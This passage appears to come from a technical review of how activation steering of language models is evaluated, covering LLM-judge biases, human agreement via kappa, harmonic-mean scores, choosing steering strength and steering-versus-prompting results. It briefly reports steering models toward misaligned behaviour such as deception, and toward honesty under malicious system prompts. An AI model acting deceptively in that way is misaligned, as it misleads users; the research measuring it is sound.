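In Soumik's tests, the order of the responses caused almost no overall bias, at most 0.04 when both responses were identical, but it can still affect individual verdicts. The usual remedy is to judge each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and call a tie if the verdicts disagree. When Claude Sonnet 4 did this with a minimal prompt, 33% of pairs were ties. With a prompt that also required step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria, 12.5% were ties. Agreement with humans was then 69.5%, compared with 58% for the minimal prompt without swapping.

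Swapping the order also reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 73% to 62% on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one response is clearly better but the other is superficially attractive. A tie, in which the judge chose correctly in one order and wrongly in the other, counted as an error. This matters less in a steering study, because the experimenter needs a reliable average, not a winner for every prompt. Wu and colleagues count a tie as half a win when they compare steering methods, and the same rule works here. If the steered answer wins in both orders on 60 of 400 prompts, loses in both on 180 and ties on the other 160, its win rate is (60 + 80)/400, or 35%. The report should also give the three counts, since a win rate of 50% could mean that every pair tied or that steering helped half the users and harmed the other half.

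Judges also tend to favour text from their own model. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites later work that links this preference to how familiar the text is to the judge. The bias may not cancel out in a steering study, even though the same model writes both answers. If familiarity is the cause, a judge related to that model may favour the unsteered answer, because it is closer to what the judge would write. A judge from a different model family is therefore safer.

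*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that telling a judge whose text it is reading can bias it in either direction. The judge in a steering study should therefore see only "Response A" and "Response B", in random order, with no mention of steering. It could still recognize steered answers by their mentions of the Eiffel Tower, so it helps to mix in answers from the prompted arm, which mention the tower too. The same paper cites evidence that sentiment influences judges, so a vector that makes answers more cheerful may raise their scores without making them more useful.

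Using several judges is another common remedy. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* takes the majority verdict of Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash, which come from three companies. This reduces errors that only one judge makes, but it cannot remove a bias that most of the judges share. Four of Soumik's five judges strongly preferred formatted text, so most judges on any panel of three drawn from those five would have shared that preference.

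### Agreement with human raters

A judge that gives a response the same score every time may still be wrong. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study of two small judges whose scores were highly repeatable but correlated only weakly with those of human raters. Checking for this requires people to score some of the same responses.

Researchers usually report the result as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

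kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose a person and a judge each call 90 of 100 responses good, and they agree on 88. If they assigned verdicts at random in those proportions, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of responses, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.33. If each called 50 responses good instead, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 88 matches would give a kappa of 0.76.

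Macocco and colleagues checked their judge on 1,200 random outputs from their comparison of prompting, fine-tuning and steering. They divided the outputs among themselves and scored them from 0 to 2 following the judge's instructions, without knowing where each output came from. They measured agreement with linear kappa, which counts a one-point difference as half a disagreement. The counts they report add up to 1,188 for each score, 12 fewer than the number sampled.

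| Score | Same score | One point apart | Two points apart | Linear kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concept | 992 | 141 | 55 | 0.78 |
| Fluency | 1,004 | 169 | 15 | 0.62 |
| Instruction following | 817 | 326 | 45 | 0.46 |

By a common rule of thumb, kappa values above 0.60 are "substantial" and values near 0.80 are "very good". The judge and the humans gave the same score slightly more often for fluency than for concept, but fluency has a lower kappa because more of that agreement would be expected by chance. Based on the counts, random scoring would have produced less than half as much disagreement on fluency as on concept, presumably because most outputs got the same fluency score.

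The low value for instruction following comes from 176 cases in which the humans gave a 1 and the judge gave a 2. Many of these outputs merely elaborated on the instruction. Given the prompt "Explain a belief", for example, a model wrote a definition of the word "belief". The judge accepted this as closely related to the instruction, but the humans thought it did not really do what the prompt asked. Macocco and colleagues say that without this mismatch, agreement would be close to that for the other scores. Counting the 176 cases as agreements, and leaving chance disagreement as it was, gives a kappa of about 0.69, which supports their claim. The mismatch is still a problem for anyone measuring helpfulness, because a relevance judge is likely to overrate an answer that only restates the request.

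Human raters sometimes disagree too, so a judge's kappa should be compared with the kappa between humans. Macocco and colleagues' raters had an average kappa of 0.82 with one another on the 30 outputs they all scored. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), three pairs of people decided whether 90 responses broke particular rules of good behaviour. The judge's kappa with the humans was 0.71, compared with 0.76 between the humans, so it agreed with them nearly as well as they agreed with each other. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) reports a kappa between 0.41 and 0.47 for its judge on whether a model gave way under pressure from the user, but the two human raters reached only 0.40 with each other on the same items. Most of the disagreement was over cases where the model partly gave way, so clearer definitions would probably help more than a better judge.

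Human scores can also be wrong. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found an example in which the reference score was 2 for a correct one-word answer and 4 for a jumble of unrelated questions. The examples where the human and judge scores differ most are therefore worth rereading before concluding that the judge is wrong.

### A small blind check

Two people can check a judge in a day or two. The following procedure is for a judge that scores the helpfulness of each response from 0 to 2.

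1. Choose 100 test prompts at random and take the unsteered answer and the steered answer at the main steering strength, which makes 200 responses. Leave out collapsed responses, because these are easy to score and would make agreement look better than it is on the rest.
2. Remove all labels and put the responses in random order, so that the two answers to a prompt rarely appear together. Add ten good answers with a false statement inserted, to see whether the raters and the judge notice.
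3. Have both people score about ten responses to the tuning prompts, discuss their disagreements and clarify the instructions. Give the judge the same final wording.
4. Have each person score all the responses alone, without seeing the judge's scores. They need to know enough about the subjects to recognise a wrong answer, or have time to look things up.
5. Calculate kappa between the two people and between each person and the judge, separately for steered and unsteered responses.
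6. Calculate the average loss of helpfulness from the human scores and again from the judge's scores on the same responses.

The last step matters most, because a judge can agree with people on most responses and still misjudge the effect of steering. Suppose humans give unsteered answers an average score of 1.8 and steered answers 1.3, while the judge gives them 1.9 and 1.7. The judge overrates unsteered answers by 0.1 and steered answers by 0.4, so it reports a loss of 0.2 instead of 0.5. If it overrated both by the same amount, it would report the correct loss.

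The sample size limits what the check can detect. If the judge agrees with a person on 85% of 100 responses, the 95% confidence interval extends about 7 percentage points either way. With 30 responses, it extends about 13. If the judge and the humans disagree about the loss by more than sampling error can explain, the experimenter should read the responses they rated differently, revise the judge's instructions on the tuning prompts, and repeat the check with new test responses.

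## Combining the scores and choosing a steering strength

Stronger steering usually brings in more of the target concept but does more damage to the output, so choosing a strength means deciding how much damage to accept. Many studies use a combined score to make this choice. But different ways of combining the same ratings can give different best strengths, including zero.

### The Eiffel Tower sweep

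The Eiffel Tower experiment reports the separate scores as well as the combined one. It steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a single sparse-autoencoder feature at layer 15, the only one at that layer that clearly represented the tower. The feature's vector had a length of 1, so the steering strength equals the length of the vector added to the activations. In this model, the typical length of an activation roughly equals its layer number, or about 15 here, and the sweep covered strengths up to about that size. At each strength, the model answered 50 prompts, using up to 256 tokens for each. GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, rated the answers from 0 to 2 for concept, relevance and fluency.

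The results fall into three ranges:

| Strength | Concept score | Relevance and fluency | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 0 | Close to 2 | Much the same as without steering |
| Around half the usual activation length | Rising | Falling abruptly | Mentions of the tower, with awkward phrasing and repetition |
| High | Falling again | Close to 0 | Strings of repeated letters |

Half the usual activation length would be 7 or 8. By the experiment's other description, the best strength is about twice the feature's highest recorded activation of 4.77, or about 9.5. Both figures are far below the setting for Golden Gate Claude, whose feature was held at ten times its recorded maximum. The same multiple for the Eiffel Tower feature would be 48, but anything above 20 almost always produced gibberish. It is unclear from the experiment why the larger model could be steered so much more strongly.

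Other studies find a similar rise and fall, with exceptions. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested strengths from 1 to 20 on various traits. Most traits peaked at low to moderate strengths, while coherence and relevance fell steadily towards zero. A few traits, mainly formatting and style, kept benefiting from stronger steering. Wu and colleagues found that the concept score rose and then fell when they steered earlier layers of Gemma 2, but kept rising at later layers. A sweep may therefore show no peak in the target effect, although relevance fell with strength in every case.

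The averages also hide a lot of variation between prompts. At the same strength, the steered Llama answered some prompts well and failed completely on others, so an average fluency of 1.0 may describe very few of the answers.

The experiment picked the strength with the highest combined score and tested it on 400 new prompts, this time allowing up to 512 tokens.

| Steered answers | Concept | Relevance | Fluency | Combined score |
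| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sweep, 50 prompts | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.45 |
| Test, 400 prompts | 1.03 | 1.35 | 0.78 | 0.44 |

An unsteered model instructed to mention the tower in every response had a combined score of 1.67 on the test and a fluency score of 1.55.

The combined score in the last column hardly changed between the sweep and the test, but all three of its components did, so the differences are visible only in the component scores. The test answers mentioned the tower more and were less fluent. This could be because longer answers leave more room for both mentions and loops, or because 50 prompts give only rough averages.

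### Why an arithmetic mean selects no steering

Averaging the three scores defeats the purpose of the experiment because it makes zero the best steering strength. An ideal unsteered model never mentions the tower but is perfectly relevant and fluent, so it scores 0, 2 and 2, with a mean of 1.33. The steered model's test scores of 1.03, 1.35 and 0.78 have a mean of 1.05.

The mean gives equal weight to concept, relevance and fluency. Steering raised the concept score by 1.03 points but lowered relevance by 0.65 and fluency by 1.22, a net loss of 0.84 points. Because relevance and fluency both measure quality, quality gets two thirds of the weight.

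Giving the concept more weight can reverse the result. If the other two scores share the remaining weight equally, the steered model scores higher once the concept's weight exceeds about 0.48. An experimenter using the same 400 answers would therefore conclude that steering was worthwhile with a weight of 0.50 but not with 0.45.

### The harmonic mean

AxBench avoids this problem by using the harmonic mean:

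combined score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

C is the concept score, I is relevance to the instruction and F is fluency. If any of them is zero, the combined score is zero. Each score can be 0, 1 or 2, which allows 27 combinations, but the formula gives only five different results.

| The three scores, in any order | Number of combinations | Combined score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one 0 | 19 | 0 |
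| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 2 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 1, 2, 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 1 | 2 |

An unsteered answer that does not mention the tower now scores 0 however good it is, so the formula no longer favours the unsteered model. But the combined score cannot measure side effects, because the unsteered model scores at or near zero and almost any steering that sometimes works will look like an improvement.

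The result also depends on when the averaging happens. Applying the formula to the three test averages gives

3 / (1/1.03 + 1/1.35 + 1/0.78) = 1.00

but the reported score is 0.44, because the experiment applied the formula to each response first and then averaged the results. The sweep has the same gap, with 1.00 from the averages and 0.45 from the responses.

Two hypothetical models show where the difference comes from. Every answer from model A scores 1 on every measure. Half of model B's answers are gibberish about the tower, and the other half are excellent but never mention it.

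| | Concept | Relevance | Fluency | Combined score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A, every answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Model B, first half | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B, second half | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Model B, average | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both models average 1 on each score, so the harmonic mean of the averages is 1 for both. But none of model B's answers mentions the tower while also being relevant and readable, and we can see this only by calculating the harmonic mean for each response and then averaging the results. This average is never higher than the harmonic mean of the average scores, and the gap grows as high scores on different qualities fall on different answers.

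The average of 0.44 also sets a minimum for how often steering failed. The lowest combined score above zero is 1, so at most 44% of the steered answers scored above zero. At least 56% therefore scored zero on at least one of the concept, relevance and fluency, which can't be worked out from the three separate averages.

Yang and colleagues state that they calculate the score for each response before averaging. If a paper doesn't specify the order, it could be reporting either number, and here one is more than twice the other. It also helps to report the share of responses with a combined score of zero and which of the three scores caused the zero, because that shows whether steering was too weak or too strong.

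### What a single score hides

The harmonic mean has no visible weights, but it still values some improvements far more than others.

| Change in one response (concept, relevance, fluency) | Gain in combined score |
| --- | --- |
| 0, 2, 2 to 1, 2, 2 | 1.5 |
| 1, 2, 2 to 2, 2, 2 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1, 1 to 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 |
| 1, 1, 1 to 2, 1, 1 | 0.2 |

Adding one awkward mention of the tower to an otherwise perfect answer raises the combined score three times as much as then making that mention natural. If the answer doesn't mention the tower, fluency can fall from 2 to 0 without changing the combined score. A score of 1.5 is also ambiguous, since it could mean a faint mention of the concept, a slightly irrelevant answer or some clumsy phrasing. Most users would not consider these equally bad.

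Overlapping scores also create a hidden weight, because whatever they share is counted more than once. In the Eiffel Tower sweep, relevance and fluency had a correlation of 0.8, so two of the three scores largely measured the same thing. Both tended to fall as the concept score rose. Later tuning two or eight features together by harmonic mean improved relevance and fluency but slightly lowered the concept score. The harmonic mean prevents the concept from disappearing altogether, but it can still favour quality over the target effect.

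Changing the weights in a combined score can show whether a conclusion depends on them. Yang and colleagues' average side effect gives eleven measures equal weight, and they report that no steering method they tested both brought in more of the concept than their generated prompts and had a smaller average side effect. They then drew a million random sets of weights and looked for any other method, at any strength, that beat the prompts on both counts. When all sets of weights were equally likely, no method did so in 99.8% of draws for Gemma 2 2B and 99.9% for the 9B model. When most of the weight usually fell on a few measures, the figures were 88.6% and 92.1%. The conclusion is therefore robust if all eleven measures matter to the reader, but less so if only one or two do. This check needs no new responses, so any study that uses a weighted score could include it.

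A second objection is that the combined score changes in coarse steps and can drop by 0.5 or more when the judge takes off a single point. A search for good settings also gets no guidance where every answer scores zero, because a near miss scores the same as gibberish. To address this, the Eiffel Tower experiment added a small penalty wherever the combined score was zero, based on how repetitive the answer was and how unlikely the unsteered model would have been to write it.

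These coarse scores are also noisy. Suppose that out of 100 answers, 65 have a combined score of 0, 15 score 1, 10 score 1.2, 8 score 1.5 and 2 score 2. The average is 0.43, close to the Eiffel Tower result, and the standard deviation is about 0.61. With 50 prompts, the 95% confidence interval extends 0.17 either way, so a strength with a true average of 0.43 could easily score 0.30 or 0.55 in a test. The Eiffel Tower curve was very noisy. AxBench chooses a strength for each concept from only five prompts, and the same spread would give an interval of about 0.53 either way. That is acceptable for ranking methods over 500 concepts, since most of the errors average out, but the strength it selects for any one concept is not very reliable.

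Fitting a smooth curve to the noisy scores is safer than choosing the setting with the highest score, which might be luck. When tuning several features, the Eiffel Tower experiment used Bayesian optimisation, which fits such a curve and uses it to decide which settings to try next. The experiment remeasured the most promising setting every five steps, and compared settings by the curve's estimates rather than their best measured scores.

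### Three ways to choose a strength

The main options are to maximise a combined score, to maximise the target effect while keeping quality above a floor, or to report results at every strength and leave the choice to the reader. This invented sweep shows how these options differ. The combined score is an average over responses, so it can't be calculated from the other columns.

| Strength | Concept | Relevance | Fluency | Combined score |
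| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.75 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 12 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.10 |

Maximising the combined score selects a strength of 8. This method is quick and prevents the experimenter from picking a favourite, but it reduces fluency by 26% without anyone explicitly deciding that the loss is acceptable. Requiring relevance and fluency to each stay at or above 90% of their unsteered values selects 6. Maximising the concept score alone would select 10.

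#### Quality floors

Herbster and colleagues choose the layer, the strength and the tokens to steer by maximising honesty or compassion, subject to a floor on coherence of 90% of its value for the unsteered model with the benign system prompt. A floor makes the acceptable damage explicit, so readers who disagree with 90% can apply their own limit if the paper reports the full sweep.

A floor protects only the quality it covers. Herbster and colleagues define coherence as fluency, structure and grammar. With Llama 3.3 70B, adding a fixed vector at the chosen settings still lowered scores on all three of their capability benchmarks, including MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The floor also applied to single answers, and under the same method coherence fell from turn to turn in ten-turn conversations with an emotionally distressed user. A floor for helpfulness, preferably measured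 on tasks with known answers, would catch some of this damage, and a product meant for long conversations needs to be tested on long conversations.

An average can also meet the floor while some answers collapse. If unsteered fluency is 1.9, the 90% floor is 1.71. Steering could turn one answer in ten into gibberish that scores 0, leave the other nine at 1.9, and still average 1.71. A separate limit on the collapse rate prevents this, for example at most one percentage point above the unsteered rate.

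Some studies set an absolute floor instead of a relative one. For their endless sea story, Wei and colleagues tried eight strengths at each of 28 layers, adding vectors between 5% and 50% as long as a typical activation. Of the 224 combinations, they kept those with an average coherence score above 2.5, then picked eight coherent ones spread evenly between calm and storm. An absolute floor guarantees readers a minimum standard, but a weak model may fail it even without steering. A relative floor avoids this problem by isolating the effect of steering, though a model whose output was already poor can pass it.

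*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes the choice of strength as still largely heuristic and suggests applying limits in two steps. The experimenter first finds the largest strength that does not cause clear degeneration, such as output that no longer depends on the prompt. Within that range, they choose the strength that brings in the most of the concept while keeping the loss of quality under a set limit. The paper's example is a limit on the rise in cross-entropy, which is the log of perplexity. Repetitive loops can have very low perplexity, so a limit based on judged fluency would be safer.

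#### Searching for a fixed level of quality

To compare methods fairly, Heyman and Vandeputte set a target coherence rather than a minimum. They find the steering strength at which each method reaches that target, then compare the trait scores there. The search starts with a range from 0 to 10 and tests the midpoint. If coherence is above the target, the search continues in the upper half of the range. Otherwise, it continues in the lower half.

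Suppose the target coherence is 80 and a strength of 5 gives 45. That is too low, so the search tries 2.5, which gives 92. It then tries 3.75, which gives 76, and 3.125, which gives 84. Ten halvings narrow the range of strengths to less than 0.01. Suppose the nearest results on either side of the target are a coherence of 81 with a trait score of 64 and a coherence of 79 with a trait score of 68. Interpolating between them gives a trait score of 66 at a coherence of 80.

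This takes far fewer tests than a fine grid, but it assumes that coherence falls steadily as strength rises. That may not hold for clamping. Wu and colleagues found that clamping a feature at a low value affected Gemma 2 much as clamping it at a high value did. In both cases, the outputs contained more of the concept and were less relevant. Noise is also a risk, because one unlucky average can send the search into the wrong half, and it never returns. Running a coarse sweep first shows whether the curve is smooth enough for this kind of search.

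#### A different strength for each token

A single strength has to be a compromise, because prompts and tokens differ in how much steering they need. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) instead calculates a strength for each token:

α = the largest value for which d(h + αv) ≤ ε

Here d is the distance between the steered activation and the average activation for texts that show the target behaviour. This distance is scaled by how much those texts' activations normally vary in each direction (the Mahalanobis distance). The largest distance allowed is ε.

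In one dimension, suppose the target texts average 10 along the steering direction with a standard deviation of 2, and the limit is two standard deviations from the average. The furthest permitted point is 14, so a token at 5 moves by 9 units, while a token at 12, which already resembles the target texts, moves by only 2. With many dimensions, moving along the steering vector may never reach the permitted region, in which case the method moves the activation as close to the region as it can.

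The experimenter still has to choose ε, and its value affects both how much of the concept appears in the output and how much the output's quality suffers. Choosing ε therefore requires the same sweep and quality checks as choosing the steering strength.

#### The whole trade-off curve

The third option is to plot the target effect against the side effects at every strength. This shows which strengths are never worth using. In the invented sweep, a strength of 12 produces less of the concept than 8, and the outputs are also less relevant and less fluent. Yang and colleagues end their trade-off curves at the highest concept score for this reason. Between 0 and 10, increasing the concept always reduces relevance or fluency, so the right choice depends on the purpose. A strength of 8 might be acceptable for a museum's chatbot, while 6 might be the limit for a general assistant.

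Curves also make comparisons between methods fairer. If a second method has a fluency of 1.7 at a concept score of 0.7 and 1.5 at 1.1, interpolation gives about 1.6 at 0.9, where the first method has 1.4. Comparing each method only at its own best combined score could hide this difference, because the two might reach their best combined scores at very different concept scores.

A curve works best with a floor, because the curve alone doesn't determine which steering strength to use. A developer can choose the strength with the floor, then use the curve to see how that choice would change if the floor were 80% or 95%. The plot should have a separate line for each quality that matters, since adding the qualities together would again hide their weights.

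### Testing the choice on new prompts

Whichever rule is used, luck has usually raised the selected strength's scores on the tuning prompts. The earlier example of fourteen equally good strengths showed this for a combined score, and it happens with floors too. Suppose the floor for fluency is 1.71 and a strength has a true average of 1.65, so it should fail. With 50 prompts and a standard deviation of 0.6, its measured average will still pass about 24% of the time. If three strengths have this true average and their errors are independent, there is a 56% chance that at least one passes. Choosing the strongest setting that passes then favours settings that passed by luck. A stricter rule would require the whole confidence interval on the tuning prompts to be above the floor.

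A test on new prompts gives an estimate without this bias if the strength is fixed beforehand. The test should use the answer length, temperature and repetition penalty planned for actual use.

Testing a strength on new prompts from the same collection doesn't show how it will work on other kinds of request. Yang and colleagues chose a strength of 0.8 for their difference-of-means vector on English prompts, then used it on Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones. On Gemma 2 2B, the average gain in concept score was almost the same, at 0.31, but the loss of relevance rose from 0.27 to 0.61 and the loss of fluency from 0.26 to 0.58. If they had measured only the concept score, the strength would have seemed to work equally well in all five languages.

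Testing the strengths just above and below the chosen one is also worthwhile. For the fixed vector in Herbster and colleagues' experiments, a small change in strength or layer made the results much worse. A setting this sensitive is risky even if it passes the test, because a slightly different prompt or model version could also make the results much worse. A weaker setting is probably the better choice if it gives nearly as much of the target effect and its neighbours also pass.

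If the chosen strength fails the test, the experimenter can choose another, but the test prompts have now influenced the choice and become tuning prompts. The new strength needs to be tested on new prompts, so it is sensible to reserve some from the start.

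## What published comparisons have found

Most published studies compare steering with prompting, since there is little reason to alter a model's activations if asking for the behaviour works as well. The broadest comparison is SteerScope, the benchmark that produced Yang and colleagues' results in earlier sections. There, prompting has the best balance between target effect and side effects. Other studies have found that steering does better on some tasks, and a few of their results contradict one another.

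### SteerScope

Yang and colleagues tested 23 methods on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Nineteen are steering methods, which intervene on the model's activations. Eight of these, including difference of means, work from recorded activations or ready-made sparse-autoencoder features, and the other eleven learn their interventions through training. The remaining four methods do not intervene on the activations: the generated prompt and the fixed one-sentence prompt described earlier, full fine-tuning, and LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights.

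SteerScope has fifteen metrics. One is the concept score, and eleven measure side effects: relevance, fluency, IFEval, accuracy on four sets of questions with known answers, two kinds of social bias, compliance with harmful requests, and refusal of harmless ones. The last three measure how well a method transfers to other languages, how much training data it needs, and how much its results depend on which examples it gets. The average side effect is the mean of the eleven losses, each as a share of its metric's range, so 0.10 means an average loss of a tenth of the range.

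The generated prompt has no strength to vary, so it gives one result per model, while the steering methods give 244 results across all their strengths. None of the 244 had both a higher concept score and a smaller average side effect than the prompt. A-PSR, a version of Heyman and Vandeputte's method that steers every layer and adjusts its strength at each token, had a higher concept score than the prompt on both models. Its average side effects were also larger, at 0.11 and 0.12, so the choice between A-PSR and the prompt depends on how important the higher concept score is.

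The table shows how each steering method's scores differ from the unsteered model's. Scores are on scales from 0 to 2 and cover 50 concepts with 20 English instructions each. Results for each method are from the strength that gave it the best combined score.

| Method | Concept gain, 2B | Fluency loss, 2B | Concept gain, 9B | Fluency loss, 9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generated prompt | 0.957 | 0.014 | 1.084 | 0.042 |
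| Fixed prompt | 0.765 | 0.019 | 1.453 | −0.026 |
| LoRA | 1.078 | 0.028 | 0.819 | 0.105 |
| A-PSR | 1.312 | 0.068 | 1.410 | 0.104 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.706 | 0.348 | 0.193 | 0.255 |
| Difference of means | 0.314 | 0.260 | 0.457 | 0.138 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.158 | 0.128 | 0.199 | 0.232 |

On the 2B model, difference of means lost about 19 times as much fluency as the generated prompt (0.260 against 0.014) and gained a third as much of the concept. The fluency gap is much too large to be noise. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.6 and a correlation of 0.3 within each concept, as in the earlier examples, the 95% confidence interval for each fluency loss is about ±0.10. By that rough estimate, the fluency gaps between the generated prompt, LoRA and A-PSR on the 2B model could be due to chance.

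Trained methods generally had a better balance than untrained ones. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because training gives a method feedback on the text it produces, which a vector computed from averages doesn't get. However, the supervised steering vector, which was trained, did badly on both models.

Steering's one clear advantage on the 9B model was over the fixed prompt. A-PSR and the fixed prompt added nearly the same amount of the concept, but A-PSR lost 0.198 points of relevance and the prompt lost 0.514. The generated prompt lost 0.038, with a smaller concept gain. An experimenter who compared steering only with the fixed prompt might have concluded that steering was better than prompting.

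The amount of training data also affects the comparison. In a separate test with 24 labelled examples per concept instead of 144, A-PSR's gain in combined score fell below the generated prompt's on both models. A-PSR gained 0.63 against the prompt's 0.79 on the 2B model, and 0.91 against 1.06 on the 9B model. Difference of means kept more of its effect with fewer examples, but that effect was small to begin with.

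### Prompts in other languages

The earlier results for difference of means in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish were fairly typical. On the 2B model, 13 methods had a large enough effect in English for a comparison. The concept gain usually changed little, but relevance fell further for 11 of the 13 methods and fluency fell further for 9.

Yang and colleagues also calculate how much of the gain in combined score each method keeps:

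retention = average gain in the other four languages / gain in English

The generated prompt kept 100% on the 2B model and 95% on the 9B, while A-PSR kept 92% and 96%. Difference of means kept only 46% on the 2B model but 88% on the 9B, where its fluency loss rose from 0.14 to 0.20 instead of doubling. The severe damage in other languages may therefore mainly affect small models, but two models are too few to establish that.

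### Weights, judge and models

Fluency has little effect on the average side effect when all eleven side effects are weighted equally. A complete loss of fluency would raise the average by only 0.09, and the loss of 0.260 from difference of means raises it by about 0.012. Prompting's position is less secure when a few measures get most of the weight, as the random-weights test in the previous section showed.

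Yang and colleagues scored five of the eleven measures from the probabilities of the possible answers, so these measures involve no written answer. Four measures could improve when a model's output breaks down, because gibberish is neither a harmful answer nor a refusal, and a model that picks answers at random shows no consistent social bias. This might help explain why the methods ranked so differently on refusals of harmless requests than on most of the other measures. Any such error makes badly damaged steered models look better than they are, so correcting it would probably strengthen the case for prompting.

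There is little evidence that the judge's ratings are reliable. Yang and colleagues rely on a check from AxBench in which five people each rated 30 steered outputs. The judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with the human ratings, which had a correlation of 0.57 with each other. The judge was about as good as another human rater, but the humans did not agree very closely. Yang and colleagues report no human check of their own, even for the other four languages.

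The choice of models is a bigger limitation. Gemma 2 dates from 2024, and the 2B and 9B versions are small by current standards. Most methods steer only layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the 2B model but 48% of the way through the 9B. A method that works best at another depth would do badly for that reason alone.

The reversal test described earlier supports the finding that weak steering can improve unrelated scores, but it used only multiple-choice questions on the 2B model. The improvement may not carry over to written answers.

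### Other comparisons with prompting

Wu and colleagues had found in AxBench that prompting and fine-tuning beat steering, including steering with sparse autoencoders. SteerScope partly updates that ranking. By the same combined score, A-PSR beat the generated prompt, gaining 0.95 against 0.84 on the 2B model and 1.18 against 1.03 on the 9B model. Single sparse-autoencoder features still gained less than 0.1 on both models, even though the concepts come from descriptions of such features.

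Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, report much heavier damage. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours with difference-of-means vectors and had GPT-4.1 score the answers from 0 to 100. Coherence averaged 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting. Relevance averaged 44.0 under steering, compared with 78.6 for prompted Llama and 82.4 for a prompted version of GPT-4.

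Bas and Novak report these averages over "all trials" but do not say which strengths that includes. They tested strengths from 1 to 20, and coherence approached zero at the highest strengths. Suppose a vector has a coherence of 88 over the weakest quarter of the tested range, 50 over the middle half and 20 over the strongest quarter. Its average is 52, although a developer who stayed in the weakest quarter would see no damage. If Bas and Novak averaged over the whole range, their results depend heavily on the maximum strength they chose to test.

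Their scores for the target behaviours show that the choice of target matters too:

| Target | Steering | Prompting the same model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak argue that a vector can shift a model's general disposition but cannot supply the facts needed to imitate a particular person. This is plausible, since a single direction can encode little biographical detail. But they also write that personality traits peaked lower than character types in the sweep and declined sooner, which is the opposite of what the table suggests. The two results can't come from the same average over strengths, so the ranking of targets needs confirmation.

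A small experiment in January 2025 tested Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that takes a request such as "be funny" and chooses which sparse-autoencoder features to change. Across ten requests with 30 prompts each, steering lowered coherence by about 0.6 points on a scale from 1 to 5 and was no better than a plain instruction at changing the behaviour. Using both together changed the behaviour most, but coherence still fell. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, having a language model pick the features changed the behaviour more than Auto Steer did and produced more coherent text, so some of the damage came from a poor choice of features.

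Braun and colleagues make a stronger case for combining steering with prompting. In their tests on summaries, steering controlled small models better than prompting, while the two were about equal on larger models. The advantage on small models depended on steering strength. For Llama 3.2 1B, the average sentiment score was −0.08 with a neutral prompt, 0.27 with a prompt for optimism, 0.20 with steering at strength 1, and 0.79 at strength 2. Steering therefore clearly beat the prompt only at a strength that often damaged the summaries.

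On Gemma 3 12B, steering at a strength of 0.5 with a matching instruction shifted sentiment by about 0.5, while steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5 for a similar shift. At any given strength, the combination did more damage than steering alone, so its benefit comes from allowing weaker steering. This may explain why the Goodfire experiment, which added an instruction to Auto Steer without deliberately reducing the strength, found no coherence benefit.

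### Adding a concept and removing a behaviour

Macocco and colleagues found that the better method depends on whether the aim is to add something or remove it. Prompting and fine-tuning introduced concepts such as "carrot" more successfully than steering and produced more fluent text. For removing toxicity, all three steering methods worked better than prompting or fine-tuning.

The removal test used prompts written to provoke toxic replies. The prompted arm added one of ten instructions, such as a request for a completion that was as harmless and ethical as possible. Steering worked better, possibly because it keeps acting on the activations while the model writes, whereas the provocation that follows an instruction can weaken the instruction's effect. Macocco and colleagues point out that more carefully developed prompts might close the gap.

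However, the result has a serious gap because it does not show whether steering damaged some answers while removing toxicity. Their toxicity judge does not assess coherence or relevance, so gibberish without offensive content gets full marks. Their reported fluency scores come from the experiments on adding concepts, and the relevance judge often failed to return a score for the toxic prompts because of its own safety training. Braun and colleagues could not test toxicity removal because their unsteered summaries contained almost no toxicity.

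Herbster and colleagues provide better evidence that steering can suppress unwanted behaviour while keeping the text coherent. When they steered Llama 3.3 70B against the malicious system prompts described earlier, honesty scored about 62 to 77 out of 100 at the best settings, with coherence of about 87 to 89. Compassion scored 71 to 78, with coherence of 87 to 95.

Their 90% floor guarantees much of that coherence, so the informative result is how much honesty and compassion they achieved while staying above it. They did not test a corrective instruction alongside the malicious one, so the experiment does not show that steering works better than prompting here.

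Two of their three methods steer only tokens that fall on the wrong side of a boundary between honest and dishonest activations. One of them reflects the activation across the boundary:

new position = old position + 2α × (boundary − old position)

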